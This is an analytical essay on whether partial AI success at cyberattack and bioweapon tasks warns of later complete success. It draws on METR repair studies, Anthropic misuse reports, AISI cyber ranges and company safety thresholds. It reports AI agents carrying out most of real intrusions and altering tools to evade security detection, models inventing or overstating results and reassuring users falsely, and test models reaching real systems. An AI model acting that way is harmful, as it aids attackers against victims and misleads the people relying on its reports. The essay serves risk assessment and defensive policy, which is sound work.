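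| Reader's chance of correcting each error | Plan with 4 fatal errors | Plan with 2 fatal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 81% |
| 60% | 13% | 36% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 9% |

A better plan helps every reader, but it helps weaker readers proportionally more. Halving the number of errors makes the strongest reader in the table about a fifth more likely to succeed, and the weakest about 11 times more likely. This is a good argument for taking flawed but improving protocols seriously, because each improvement enables people to succeed who could not have repaired the previous version.

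The argument assumes that the remaining errors are no harder to spot than the ones the newer model no longer makes, and Anthropic's latest results cast doubt on that. Mythos 5.1 almost never invents a scientific paper, a mistake anyone can catch by looking the paper up. It sometimes misreports what a real paper found, and a reader has to know the subject to notice. Testers also found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and others that were guesses. If c falls as k falls, a plan with two errors may be no easier for an outsider to repair than a plan with four.

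In the crop exercise, the specialists using Mythos 5.1 noticed that several of the genes they wanted to combine would interfere with one another, a problem the model had not mentioned. The non-specialists' plans still scored nearly as well, which could mean that such details rarely matter or that graders can't tell from a written plan which details will matter.

A user might also ask the model to find the errors. The outside testers of Mythos 5 planted scientific flaws in their requests, and the model often detected them but carried out the flawed requests anyway. It also recovered poorly when people pointed out its mistakes. Mythos 5.1 recovered better. It tended to assure users that obstacles were not a problem, but it readily revised its plans when somebody objected. This helps users who know what to object to, but a model that gives way whenever somebody challenges it can't reliably show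 other users which parts of the plan are sound.

Anthropic thinks better prompts and software could reduce some of these faults, which would help outsiders more than specialists. Later results cast some doubt on the experts' impression that a model helps most where the user knows least. In the chemistry tests of Mythos 5, non-experts benefited, but Anthropic found that users with more expertise benefited more.

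## How much work remains for the person who completes the job

Someone with the skill to repair a model's work may still do better to ignore it and start again. They have to read the work, decide which parts to trust and fix the rest, and an experienced person can sometimes do the whole job in that time. Partial output saves time only if

c + r < t,

where c is the time the person spends checking the output, r is the time they spend repairing it, and t is the time they would need to do the job without it.

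Nobody has to repair everything they check. A person can throw away a hopeless attempt and lose only the checking time. The earlier test for imperfect leads therefore applies, with t − r as the time that each usable attempt saves. If a share q of attempts are worth repairing, using the model saves time on average when

c < q(t − r).

Suppose a job takes ten hours unaided, half of the model's attempts are worth repairing, and a repair takes four hours. The person saves time on average if checking an attempt takes less than three hours. If only one attempt in ten is worth repairing, checking has to take less than 36 minutes.

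For a novice who could never do the job alone, t is infinite. Any repair they can make is a gain, but they may not be able to make one. The condition matters most for skilled people, like the expert in the earlier example who gained so much from eight finished steps. That example ignored the time the expert would need to check those steps.

### Fifteen submissions from an early-2025 model

The best figures for r come from ordinary programming. In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, described a small study of an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours on each task. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time.

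METR then read one submission for each of 15 tasks and found none that the project could merge (accept into its official code) without changes. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each one. The average was 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that had failed.

| Submissions | Number | Estimated repair time | Time left for checking, out of 78 minutes |
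|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 4 | 26 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Failed the tests | 11 | about 48 minutes | about 30 minutes |
| All | 15 | 42 minutes | 36 minutes |

On these figures, even the failed submissions could have saved a developer time, although a pass/fail score would have counted them as zero. Test results were also a poor guide to how much work remained in individual cases. One submission failed two tests because it ignored settings that users had chosen, and METR estimated that it would take 20 minutes to fix. Another did its main job correctly but lacked adequate tests and documentation, which METR estimated would take 30 minutes to fix.

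The estimates are weak, however. Four submissions are too few for a reliable average, and METR calls its repair times very rough and subjective. The people who estimated those times were not the projects' developers, and they had the finished human solution, which would make the remaining work look easier than it would to someone solving the problem for the first time. The 78 minutes is an average for all 18 tasks, so if the agent passed the tests mainly on shorter tasks, a developer had less time to save.

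METR estimated how long it would take to fix the code but left out the time a developer would need to read it and find the faults, which is the study's biggest omission. The study therefore shows how quick this checking would have to be, but not whether it was that quick.

### Submissions from later models

METR (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale with five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. It paid four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI submissions without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the submissions that passed the automated tests.

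That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. When they reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68% of them, so some rejections reflect a strict reviewer more than bad code.

The later study's tasks were much easier, so the rise from no mergeable submissions to about half of those that passed the tests is not clear evidence of rapid progress. The human solutions in the later study changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier one. Neither study let the agent respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human developer normally would. The agent might have fixed many of the faults after one round of comments.

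Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's submissions only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. But many more of Opus 4's rejected submissions did what they were supposed to do and failed only on code quality, such as style or length. Its rejected work therefore probably needed less work to finish, which is progress that the acceptance rate doesn't measure.

The maintainers also recorded how long each review took (c) and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves (t), but METR's report gives no results for either.

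All these models are now old. A common measure of progress is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models. That figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and such figures can be much lower under a stricter judge. In METR's study with the maintainers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks of about 50 minutes when automated tests judged its work, but only about 8 minutes when the maintainers did.

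Current models still leave some work for people. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tried six of them on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026). A person finishing a long job that one of these models started may have a smaller share left to do than in 2025, but far more output to check.

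### Timing the whole job

Researchers can avoid estimating c and r separately by timing people from start to finish. METR did this in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each task. METR (2026) reports that tasks in that trial took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The 18 tasks in the repair study came from the same trial, so the two results can be roughly compared. A 78-minute task that takes 19% longer takes 93 minutes. If repairs took 42 of those minutes, the other 51 would have to be spent instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. The developers in the trial worked alongside their AI tools and could ignore them, so they weren't simply repairing finished submissions. Still, the comparison shows how an apparently useful draft could slow someone down.

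The developers did not notice that they were slower. They overestimated AI's effect on their speed by an average of 40 percentage points, according to a later survey report by METR (2026). This is a reason to be careful with experts' impressions of how much time a model saves them, including the impressions of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI than without it, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include no effect.

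METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where c + r was furthest below t. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may also have kept people away.

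Timing the work was also difficult because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. Only the person's own time matters for the repair condition. If an agent works alone for three hours while its user does another task, it takes up almost none of the user's time.

In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR suggests that AI leads people to take on quick jobs they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven people who gave especially high estimates, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain.

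A newer design avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. In a November 2026 pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so it does not measure t, but it suggests that a better model can substantially reduce the human work needed to reach a given result.

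### What an attacker can leave unrepaired

An attacker has different standards from METR's participants, who were building or improving software. Someone who plans to use code once doesn't need documentation or most of the tests a maintainer would demand. In the August 2025 study, three of the 15 submissions did their main job correctly and fell short only in other ways. No project could have merged those three, but someone who only needed working code could have used them with little or no repair.

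The improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 hardly affected what maintainers accepted, but it would have mattered more to someone who didn't care about code quality. Studies of whether maintainers would merge code can therefore overstate how much work an attacker has left.

They can also understate it, because attackers have requirements that maintainers don't. An attack may have to work the first time and escape notice. If using the model's work adds a probability p of discovery, and discovery costs the attacker L hours of lost work, the condition becomes

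c + r + pL < t.

Flawed work is much more useful to an attacker with many possible victims than to one who needs a particular victim and has to stay hidden. Suppose a model's draft saves an attacker 36 minutes, after subtracting the time spent checking and repairing it. A spy who would lose 200 hours of work if discovered gains from using the draft only if it adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the chance of discovery. A criminal who would lose two hours and move on to another victim gains even if it adds almost 30 points.

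How much time AI saves also depends on what the attacker would use without it. If a free tool already does the job, t is the time it takes to run that tool, which may be much less than the time it would take to write a new one. In that case, a model can produce impressive code but save the attacker very little time.

### Intrusions that people and models carried out together

Records of real attacks show which tasks people chose to do themselves when they could use a model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to target about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

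People chose the targets and decided when to move from gathering information to attacking, whether to use stolen login details to go further into a network, and what data to take and keep. A mistake in any of these decisions would raise the risk of discovery or reduce the value of the result.

In one of Anthropic's two examples, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. In the other, the model worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. If these examples are typical, the people running the campaign had very little left to do at each stage.

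But the model made errors that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic writes that the attackers therefore had to check every claimed result carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

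Careful validation is hard to reconcile with reviews that last a few minutes. Some checks may have been quick, such as testing whether a password works, or people may have done much of the checking outside Anthropic's service, where the company could not see it. Its estimate that people contributed 10% to 20% of the effort could therefore be too low. The attackers also had to build the software that coordinated the model's work, although they could reuse it across all of their targets.

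*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 54 had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Most people seem to have used the model to prepare, then done the live work themselves or with other tools.

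We would expect this if the risk of discovery deters people from live attacks, since they can fix errors made during preparation in private. It could also be that the model refused more requests about live attacks, or that Anthropic banned some accounts before their owners got that far. The 832 accounts were also not a random sample, because Guru and colleagues chose the ones with enough detail to classify.

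They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also found that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, and concluded that the people who gain most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled. The score combines the attacker's intentions, the model's contribution and the possible damage, but it can't establish who gains most because it does not account for what the same person could have done without the model.

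### Less human work in 2026

By September 2026, the division of labour in the Chinese campaign was no longer exceptional. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and reports the same division among state groups, criminals and lone individuals. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. People still set the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen.

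In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its human operator stepped in mainly to revise the instructions for automated workflows. AI agents monitored whether security products were detecting the group's tools and changed the tools that were detected. The AI therefore did some of the checking and repair as well as the original work.

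This weakens the argument that c and r will keep partial results from being useful. When software can check whether an attempt worked, an agent can try again without taking up anyone's time. The earlier experiments with automated coaching gave models only general prompts to continue, whereas these agents received specific feedback on what had failed. People are still needed where no automatic check exists, such as for deciding whether stolen information is valuable.

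Criminals also delegated much of their work to AI. AI agents did nearly all the work when an affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole login data belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic says lone operators in several of its cases ran campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

The attackers in these cyber cases got this much help from Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are less capable than Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

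Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so the cases do not show how often such attacks succeed or how many attackers gave up on the model because its errors wasted too much time. There is also no comparison group. A criminal who breaks into ten companies with AI might have broken into eight without it, or none. The reports establish that people can complete real intrusions with a model doing most of the work, but Anthropic's claims about how much the model added rest on its investigators' judgement.

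### Whether published code leads to attacks

Security researchers often publish proof-of-concept code for security flaws, and attackers can start from that code. If unfinished code saves attackers much work, they should attack flaws with published proofs of concept more often, or sooner, than similar flaws without them.

Researchers and attackers are interested in many of the same flaws, so a simple count of attacks would not settle the matter. A serious flaw in a popular program is likely to lead to both a proof of concept and an attack, even if the attacker never sees the researcher's code. The order of events can also mislead, since a researcher may publish a proof of concept because attacks have already begun.

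Anthropic says opportunistic criminals commonly race to exploit newly patched flaws. A patch helps attackers find the flaw even if nobody publishes a proof of concept. If a patch and a proof of concept come out in the same week and attacks follow, the timing alone can't show which one helped the attackers.

A better comparison would match flaws by type of software, severity and patch date, and separate code that only triggers a flaw from code that exploits it. Finding distinctive pieces of a published proof of concept in an attacker's code would be stronger evidence that the attacker had used it. Even then, the attacker might have needed only another day to write an equivalent without it.

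## Whether partial success warns of complete success in time to act

An intermediate view is that partial progress may be harmless today but still justify preparation, because a later model may finish the task.

A partial result is a useful warning only if a later model completes the task and people have time to prepare safeguards before it does. The best evidence comes from tests that researchers have repeated on successive models, and most of those tests concern computer security.

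### Halfway through a simulated attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps of the attack. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

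Progress seems to have been more abrupt than the averages suggest. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps across its ten attempts. The three complete attempts account for 96 of those, so the other seven averaged about 18, barely more than Opus 4.6. One explanation is that a few steps near the middle were the main obstacle and the later ones were easier for a model that got that far. If so, Opus 4.6 was closer to finishing than a score of 16 out of 32 implies.

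Its score also depended on how much AISI spent. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), which cost roughly $85 for Opus 4.6. The models were still making progress as their budgets grew.

AISI soon tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which was an update to the same model rather than a new release. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second range involving the systems that run industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had never completed Cooling Tower, but it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI rightly did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

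Finishing The Last Ones is only partial progress towards a serious attack on a well-defended company, because the attacker starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and setting off a security alert carries no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks but couldn't say whether it would succeed against better-defended ones.

### Few results on the middle rungs

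Anthropic's tests show a sharper jump. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on about 1,000 software projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that searches open-source software for flaws. Each model had one try at each of roughly 7,000 places where outside data can enter the software. Anthropic graded the worst crash from each try on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next.

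| Worst crash | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | 150 to 175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1, at tier 3 | a handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, had similar results to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview produced between two and four times as many minor crashes as either model, depending on whether the tier 1 figure includes crashes that reached tier 2. If severe crashes had increased by the same factor, Mythos Preview would have had at most four at tier 3 and none at the top tier.

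Almost no attempts therefore scored in the middle tiers before the jump, and few did after it. This is partly because Anthropic recorded only the worst crash from each attempt, so an attempt that passed through tiers 3 and 4 on its way to tier 5 counts only at tier 5. But it also shows a limit of using severity scales as warnings. They work best when models spend a generation or two in the middle tiers, and here one model hardly reached those tiers before the next moved past them.

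Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser gave a clearer warning. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox. To succeed, the model had to read and write a file on the target machine, which it did twice in several hundred attempts, at a total cost of about $4,000. Both exploits worked only because the researchers had removed some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which limits what a hijacked browser can do to the rest of the computer.

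When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. In 29 more cases, it gained control of the processor's registers, the small stores of data that a processor works on directly, but did not complete an exploit. Again, few attempts stopped at this stage, and about 86% of those that got at least that far produced a working exploit.

The two early exploits were a pass/fail result, but they were more informative than hundreds of minor crashes. A few attempts would probably have produced no exploits, while several hundred were enough for a rare success to show up.

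Ben Asher and colleagues called even crude exploits concerning, and wrote on 6 March that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to "last very long". Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 32 days later. By then it had been testing the model for about a month, so it already had the stronger model at around the time the warning appeared. The prediction was right, but outsiders had only a month to act on it and Anthropic had almost no time. Some of the researchers may also have known what the next model could do, so the warning may not have been purely a forecast.

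Easier tests gave earlier signs. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that most models scored below 25% on Cybench, a common set of hacking challenges, through late 2024, but the best score had reached 82% by November 2025. Around the same time, Anthropic noticed that Opus 4.5 could do nearly every task in CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. Both signs appeared four months or more before Mythos Preview. Near-complete success on easier tests may therefore be a better early warning than the first few successes on tests of intermediate difficulty, although it is a weaker guide to how far the next model will get.

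ExploitBench has more levels between a crash and full control, and Anthropic's *exploit evals* reports that no model before Opus 4.6 made any progress on the first of these levels. But the ExploitBench results came out after Mythos Preview, so they could provide a warning only about later models.

The Last Ones, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox all recorded the same jump by the same model, so they are not independent confirmations that partial success leads to complete success. In biology, by contrast, Anthropic's testers rated Mythos 5.1's help with weapons planning no higher in September than they had rated Mythos Preview's in April, and the plans still had large gaps. Partial success in biology may yet turn out to be an early warning, but after five months nobody could tell it apart from a plateau.

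### A new test that two models passed at once

Researchers can also try to predict when a later model will complete the whole task by measuring how fast models are improving. AISI measures security tasks by how long they would take an expert, and estimates the longest task that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months.

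Such revisions matter for planning. Suppose a dangerous attack required models to handle tasks eight times as long as then-current models could, which is three doublings. Models would reach that length in two years under the November estimate and in 14 months under the February estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a small budget, so AISI could no longer measure the limit of its abilities.

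AISI had meanwhile begun building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

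OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and announced GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, so the success rate went from zero to 100% between models about two months apart. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A new test can't give an early warning if a model passes it the first time anyone uses it.

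GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero, but this is little reassurance because AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Progress also continued after a model reached a perfect score. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve the range, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. Both models score 100% on a pass/fail test, but GPT-6.2 Astra's attack is much cheaper and gives defenders less time to notice it.

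Zero Energy was also easier than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than planned, as if an attacker already had a foothold, though the models still had no login details. The range had automatic defences but no security team to respond, and AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards. The result is good evidence that the models can find a new route through a hardened network, but not that they could stay hidden in one.

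AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026. Its partial results correctly indicated the direction of change, but the dates it predicted from them kept turning out too late.

### How companies act on partial results

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide how to respond to a dangerous ability that it had not yet confirmed. Its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for cybersecurity. One criterion for Critical is that a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

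On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. ANI's *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company responded with more tests, tighter security and a pause in some internal activities. OpenAI also delayed the model's wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). Eleven days later, the company still called its evidence "preliminary" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

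OpenAI confirmed GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating on 1 September. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model had by then built working exploits for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. OpenAI gained 25 days by acting on incomplete evidence instead of waiting for confirmation.

OpenAI says a Critical rating requires safeguards while a model is still in development, not only before release. This makes sense because testing can itself be risky. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. If a company waits for a model to complete a dangerous task before adding safeguards, it may have none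 in place during the test in which the model first succeeds.

Google DeepMind's policy comes closest to the intermediate view. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels, and the company has set lower alert thresholds to warn it before a model reaches them. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that a later version might within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

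Anthropic doesn't treat its thresholds for notable results as automatic triggers. Mythos 5 fell just short of one on a virology task, but the company still judged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's biological threat models concern uplift, the added capability a model gives people, but in September the company decided that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help people with basic training. It didn't wait for evidence that such people could finish a weapon.

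In computer security, Anthropic tied its strongest measures to complete success. In March, Ben Asher and colleagues urged software developers to hurry, but wrote that Anthropic would need to consider further safeguards "if and when" models learned to exploit flaws reliably. In April, when Mythos Preview could do this, Anthropic released it only to selected partners.

None of these decisions depended on a controlled trial showing that attackers do better with the model. Requiring one would make such decisions much slower. The Active Site trial in biology used models from the summer of 2025, and several newer generations had appeared by the time its results came out.

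OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity but High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). If partial results in biology start to change as quickly as they did in hacking, OpenAI may again have to decide before it is sure.

### The cost of acting too early

False alarms often do the most harm to people trying to make software safer. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops the browser, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025. If Anthropic had withheld Opus 4.6 because it could crash programs, Mozilla might have had to wait for those reports while attackers looked for the same flaws.

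Filters can also hinder researchers. OpenAI's default filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first action in ExploitGym runs that were legitimate research on known flaws. The filters can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal who sends the same request.

Companies try to reduce this drawback by giving trusted users more access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April with 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access (Anthropic, 2026). Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, describes a similar arrangement, in which the release is broad but only a limited group of testers gets full capabilities. Large organisations with security departments can get through such a process more easily than a student or a volunteer who maintains a small project.

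GPT-2 is a better candidate for a false alarm than these restrictions, which both companies imposed after seeing their models build real exploits. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of that language model because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive text. It released the full version in November, having seen no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller ones. Outside researchers had to wait nine months to study a model that seems to have been fairly harmless, though the delay also gave OpenAI time to look for misuse.

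A false alarm can be hard to recognise even afterwards. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September, software makers had issued patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. The warning may have been exaggerated, or the patches may have removed flaws that attackers would otherwise have used.

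Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But the attackers were using familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models, so the rise does not show that the fears about newly discovered flaws were right. Still, waiting for attackers to have a model as capable as Mythos Preview would have been a mistake, because organisations with poor basic security were already in trouble.

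### The cost of acting too late

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the possible vulnerabilities it had found. Anthropic sends its reports privately and waits up to 135 days before publishing the details. The month between its March warning and its April announcement would have been far too short for maintainers to fix everything.

Limiting the release gave them more time, but only until someone else produced a similar model. The most important deadline may be when such a model becomes available with open weights, because anyone can then download it, remove its safeguards and run it in private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

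AISI describes this gap as preparation time for defenders. Four months is less than one of Anthropic's 135-day disclosure periods, and seven months is just over one and a half. Developers cannot recall an open model, so a late safeguard does little against anyone who has already downloaded the model. But AISI cautions that its measurements do not show how quickly open models will reproduce the jump made by Mythos Preview.

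### How sure a developer needs to be

Acting early makes sense if the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than its cost. Suppose that a partial result appears L months before a model completes the task, and safeguards take T months to build. A developer who waits for complete success leaves people able to use the model without safeguards for T months. Starting at the partial result has the safeguards ready L months sooner, which removes L of those unprotected months, or all T of them if L is longer than T. Starting early is worthwhile when

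p × h × min(L, T) > C,

where p is the chance that a later model completes the task, h is the harm per month while people can use that model without safeguards, and C is the extra cost of starting early, including the legitimate work it prevents.

For example, suppose the safeguards take five months and the extra cost is $10 million. The table shows how likely complete success must be for starting early to pay for itself.

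| Lead time | Harm of $10 million a month | Harm of $100 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | 10% |
| 2 months | 50% | 5% |
| 5 months or more | 20% | 2% |

If the harm is moderate and the warning comes only a month ahead, the developer would have to be certain that complete success will follow to justify acting, but a 2% chance is enough if the harm is ten times as severe and the warning comes five months ahead.

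A weak early sign can also be worth more than a strong late one. If a harm costs $100 million a month, acting on a sign that is right 30% of the time but comes five months ahead prevents an expected $150 million of harm. Acting on one that is right 90% of the time but comes one month ahead prevents $90 million. By this reasoning, the high scores on easier tests in late 2025 could have been more valuable than the two Firefox exploits in March, even though the exploits were much better evidence of what was coming.

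Whether partial success is enough reason to act also depends on what the developer would do in response. Building filters, training staff and patching software barely hinder legitimate researchers, so weak evidence can justify these steps. Withholding a model from researchers disrupts their work much more and needs stronger evidence. OpenAI partly followed this order in its response to Astra, adding tests and security in early August and formally limiting access in September, though it also paused some work at the start.

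A developer that tests a model before release can also wait for complete success and then hold the model back until the safeguards are ready. That keeps h low, and a missed warning mainly delays the product. But this only protects the public from that developer's own model. It doesn't help if a model that is already public turns out to be able to finish the task with better tools, or if a competitor releases an open model first.

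## When graded scores overstate danger and pass/fail scores understate it

Early safeguards are more worthwhile if a later model is likely to complete the task, and developers often have to judge that likelihood from a test score. Graded scores can make complete success look closer than it is, and pass/fail scores can make it look further away.

### Two models that both complete 70% of the steps

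Suppose a harmful task has nine easy steps and one bottleneck step. Testers set up the right starting conditions for every step, so a model that fails one can still try the next. Model A completes the bottleneck step and six easy ones but fails three easy ones, such as converting a file to another format. Model B completes seven easy steps but fails the other two and the bottleneck.

Both models complete 70% of the steps and fail the overall task, but a person who wants to finish the job would much rather have model A's work. The table is based on the assumptions that the steps are independent, that everyone has a 5% chance of completing the bottleneck, and that a skilled attacker has a 95% chance of completing each easy step, compared with 50% for a novice.

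| User | Chance alone | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attacker | 3% | 0.95³ = 86% | 0.95² × 0.05 = 4.5% |
| Novice | 0.01% | 0.5³ = 12.5% | 0.5² × 0.05 = 1.25% |

Testers could improve the graded score by giving more weight to steps that people find hard. If a person would complete step i with probability pᵢ, a model that reliably does that step multiplies the person's overall chance by 1/pᵢ. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, which gives

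weighted score = (sum of log(1/pᵢ) over the steps the model does) / (sum of log(1/pᵢ) over all steps).

For the skilled attacker, model A scores 96% and model B scores 10%. For the novice, they score 77% and 53%, because even the easy steps are obstacles to a novice, so no single set of weights suits both threat models. The method also requires a value of pᵢ for every step, which for most harmful tasks would be an expert's guess.

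### Easy steps and averaged errors

DeepRed, a benchmark by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, divides practice break-ins into checkpoints and gives every checkpoint equal weight. In each of its ten challenges, an agent attacks one simulated computer from another, using ordinary hacking tools and a filtered web search. Agents had three runs at each challenge, with up to 60 steps per run.

The best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the checkpoints on average. This score can overstate how close it came to a successful attack, because many agents explored the target well but failed at later stages that required planning. They made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. Some broke in as an ordinary user and started looking for the final target without trying to gain administrator rights. An agent could therefore raise its score by exploring better, without getting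 any better at planning.

Averaging can also hide critical failures, because good work elsewhere raises the score. The virology protocols that biologists wrote with Mythos Preview were mostly correct but had such failures. The same happens in harmless work. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests based on research tasks, agents that scored zero on a task under its pass/fail rule still passed 52% to 66% of its test cases on average. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 tasks, bases its ranking on a pass/fail score because every criterion is essential. It separately reports the average share of criteria met, and notes that this figure can be more useful for training a model.

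### Information that an attacker would lack

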